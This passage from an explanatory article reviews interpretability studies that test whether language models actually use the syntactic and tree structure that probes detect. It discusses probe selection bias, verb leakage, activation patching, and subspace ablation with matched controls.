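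On average, the probes did at least as well as the earlier layers' answers, which did at least as well as the model's final answers. The gap was largest in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which answered questions about sentences like the one with "promised" correctly 25% of the time, while a probe reached 90%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who should leave but fail to use this information in their answers.

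Part of the gap comes from probe selection. The reported score for each model is that of the best probe over all layers and five combinations of hidden states, which makes about 200 probes for the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. If a probe guessed at random on 48 sentences, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of 200 independent such probes would score about 70% on average. The best probes for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct and both Gemma models scored between 60 and 67%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

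The probes may also have learned an answer for each verb. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type, for example, use the same verb. To check this, Lu and colleagues trained the probe without any sentences containing a given verb, then tested it on those sentences. On the "promised" type, accuracy fell sharply in the six smaller models but not in Qwen3-14B Instruct. The probes for the smaller models had therefore relied heavily on the verb itself.

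That leaves Qwen3-14B Instruct as the best evidence that a model can encode information without using it. Here are its results on the "promised" type.

| Measurement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best probe | 100% |
| Probe tested on verbs absent from its training | 94% |
| Answers to a question | 79% |
| Choice between two paraphrases | 58% |
| Choice between two options, averaged over both orders | 94% |

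The last row weakens the main conclusion. Once the researchers balanced the order of the options, the model's answers were about as accurate as the probe's. Another scoring method gave only 50%. The model evidently can use the information, but whether it does depends on how the question is asked. In the small Qwen3 models, the answers remained less accurate than the probes' even after balancing, though those are the models whose probes relied on particular verbs.

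The study is also only indirectly about chunks. "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave" have much the same surface phrases, and the verb determines who leaves.

Lu and colleagues then pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct in the direction that the probe used to identify the right person. This didn't change any of the answers they targeted, at any strength they tried. We would expect that result if the model doesn't use that direction, though the direction may have encoded the verb.

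Activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one recorded from another sentence, was more successful. States from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed more errors than states from sentences it had answered wrongly. The effect was strongest at or near the probe's best layer in two models without instruction tuning, but ten layers after it in two instruction-tuned models. The information that affects the answer may therefore be in a different layer from the information a probe reads most easily. However, a patched state carries more than grammatical information, so this result doesn't show that grammatical information made the difference.

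### Removing what a probe finds

Ablation gives a more specific test. A linear probe reads a property from certain directions in the hidden state, which together form a subspace. The researcher removes the part of the state that lies in this subspace and lets the model continue. If H is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

x′ = x − H Hᵀ x.

For example, the state x = (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. After each sentence's state has had its own component removed this way, a probe that reads only this direction gets the same value for every sentence.

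Removing any part of a hidden state may harm a model, so the researcher also needs to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If the model does much worse without the probe's subspace than without the random one, it probably uses the information there.

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study hierarchy in a reasoning task. The prompt showed a small binary tree of numbered nodes, each of which could branch into two others. The model had to write the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. The largest model tested, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained for reasoning, gave the exact path in 88.5% of cases.

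The researchers recorded the hidden states at the numbers in the model's answer and reduced them to the 10 directions with the most variation. They then trained one probe to predict the distance between two nodes in the tree and another to predict a node's depth. In the 14B model, both probes did better than probes trained on shuffled nodes, and both did better on paths the model got right than on paths it got wrong. The depth probe was still fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual depth at its best layer. On deeper trees, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation dropped to between 0.2 and 0.3.

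Removing the six dimensions used by the two probes sharply reduced the 14B model's accuracy, far more than removing six random dimensions did. Dawes and colleagues conclude that this subspace is causally important for the task.

The random subspace is a weak control here. In a hidden state with 5,000 dimensions, six random dimensions contain on average about 0.1% of the activity. The probes' six dimensions all lie within the 10 most active directions, which contain about 90% of the variation in most layers. Removing the probes' dimensions therefore deletes a large part of the differences between states, whether or not those differences concern the tree. Six random dimensions from within the same 10 would be a closer match.

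The study also includes harder controls. Removing the six most active directions across the model's whole reasoning text reduced accuracy about as much as removing the probes' subspace, and removing the six most active at the node numbers reduced it slightly more. So the subspace matters to the task, but the experiment doesn't show that this is because it encodes hierarchy.

### Weaker results outside the tree task

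Dawes and colleagues repeated the test on mathematical word problems. They used another language model to label which steps of a solution depended on which earlier steps, then tested whether the probes could recover this structure. In the 14B reasoning model, the correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth.

The table shows how much accuracy fell on problems that the models had originally solved.

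| Model | Distance subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 14B | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Chat model, 14B | 33.8 points | 6.2 points |

For the reasoning model, the difference was about 10 problems out of 364. The effect was much larger in the chat model, but random removal also hurt that model more. The researchers therefore suggest that its computation is more fragile, not that it represents hierarchy better.

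In another test, the 14B reasoning model had to find the common ancestor of nodes in a tree. After the probes' subspace was removed, the model kept only 17 of its 33 correct answers, compared with 24 after removing a random subspace. But the removal also turned 16 wrong answers into correct ones, so overall accuracy did not change even though many individual answers did. Testing only the originally correct answers would have missed these gains and suggested a large loss.

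All of the hierarchy in this study comes from the task: the prompt describes a tree whose nodes are numbers, and the model writes a path through it as a flat list of numbers, with no phrases. The study shows how to test whether a model uses a nested structure, but it provides no evidence that a model nests "blue ball" inside "second blue ball".

### Intervening on phrase structure

A comparable test for phrases would change the grouping in a model's hidden states and measure the effect on its next-word predictions. Agarwal and colleagues mention two earlier attempts. Tucker and colleagues (2021) altered the syntactic information that probes had found, which sometimes changed the model's behaviour as predicted, but not consistently across models or probes. Eisape and colleagues (2022) intervened on GPT-2 while it was generating text. Both studies used models that are now old.

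Chen and Chin's experiment on newer models comes close to testing whether a model uses the structure. They replaced the hidden state for a verb like "think", which changed the distances that a structural probe measured between later words. But the probe also measures those distances from hidden states, so the experiment shows only that the verb affects the encoded structure. It doesn't show that the structure affects what the model writes.

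Subject-verb agreement would be a good test of whether the model uses the structure. The verb after "The mouse by the cats" should be singular because "the cats" belongs to a smaller phrase inside the subject. Suppose a researcher removes the structural probe's subspace from the states of these words and checks which verb form the model assigns a higher probability. For comparison, the researcher repeats the test but removes a random subspace that contains as much activity as the probe's.

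| Correct verb form after | No change | Probe's subspace removed | Matched subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| The mouse by the cat | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| The mouse by the cats | 94% | 61% | 91% |

The first row shows that the model still treats "mouse" as singular, so the removal hasn't erased grammatical number. The second row shows that a longer subject doesn't cause the errors. Accuracy falls only when the nearest noun would give the wrong verb, as expected if the model had lost the grouping and matched the verb to the nearest noun instead. Removing the matched subspace doesn't cause this drop.

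Even this pattern wouldn't quite prove that the model uses nesting, because the subspace might only mark "mouse" as the subject. The researcher could test subjects with more levels, such as "The mouse by the cats beside the fox", and try to change the grouping instead of removing it. In "the friend of the teachers who", the next verb should be "lives" if "who" refers to the friend and "live" if it refers to the teachers. Moving the hidden states towards one grouping should make the matching verb more likely, while the sentence's main verb should stay singular.

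If removing the subspace has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the structure, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or recompute it in later layers. A negative result would be more convincing if the subspace were removed at several layers and a newly trained probe then couldn't recover the structure.

### Which result supports which claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of result supports.

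| Result | Claim |
|---|---|
| A probe beats its baselines on new sentences | The hidden states contain information about the structure |
| A model deletes constituents from new sentences | Its answers depend on grouping or on cues that usually coincide with it |
| Pooled deletions fit a tree | The deletions, taken together, are consistent with nesting |
| Probe scores and behaviour don't match | The probe score is a poor measure of what the model can do |
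| Removing a probe's subspace does more harm than removing a matched one | The model uses something in that subspace |
| Changing the grouping changes the output as predicted, and other changes of the same size do not | The model uses the grouping |

Liu and colleagues' results support the second and third claims for phrases. Dawes and colleagues' results give some support to the fifth, but they come from trees of numbers, and the controls were either too weak or did about as much harm as the intervention being tested. To show that a model uses nested phrases, the last row must also hold for sentences in which one phrase sits inside another and the nearest word points to the wrong answer.
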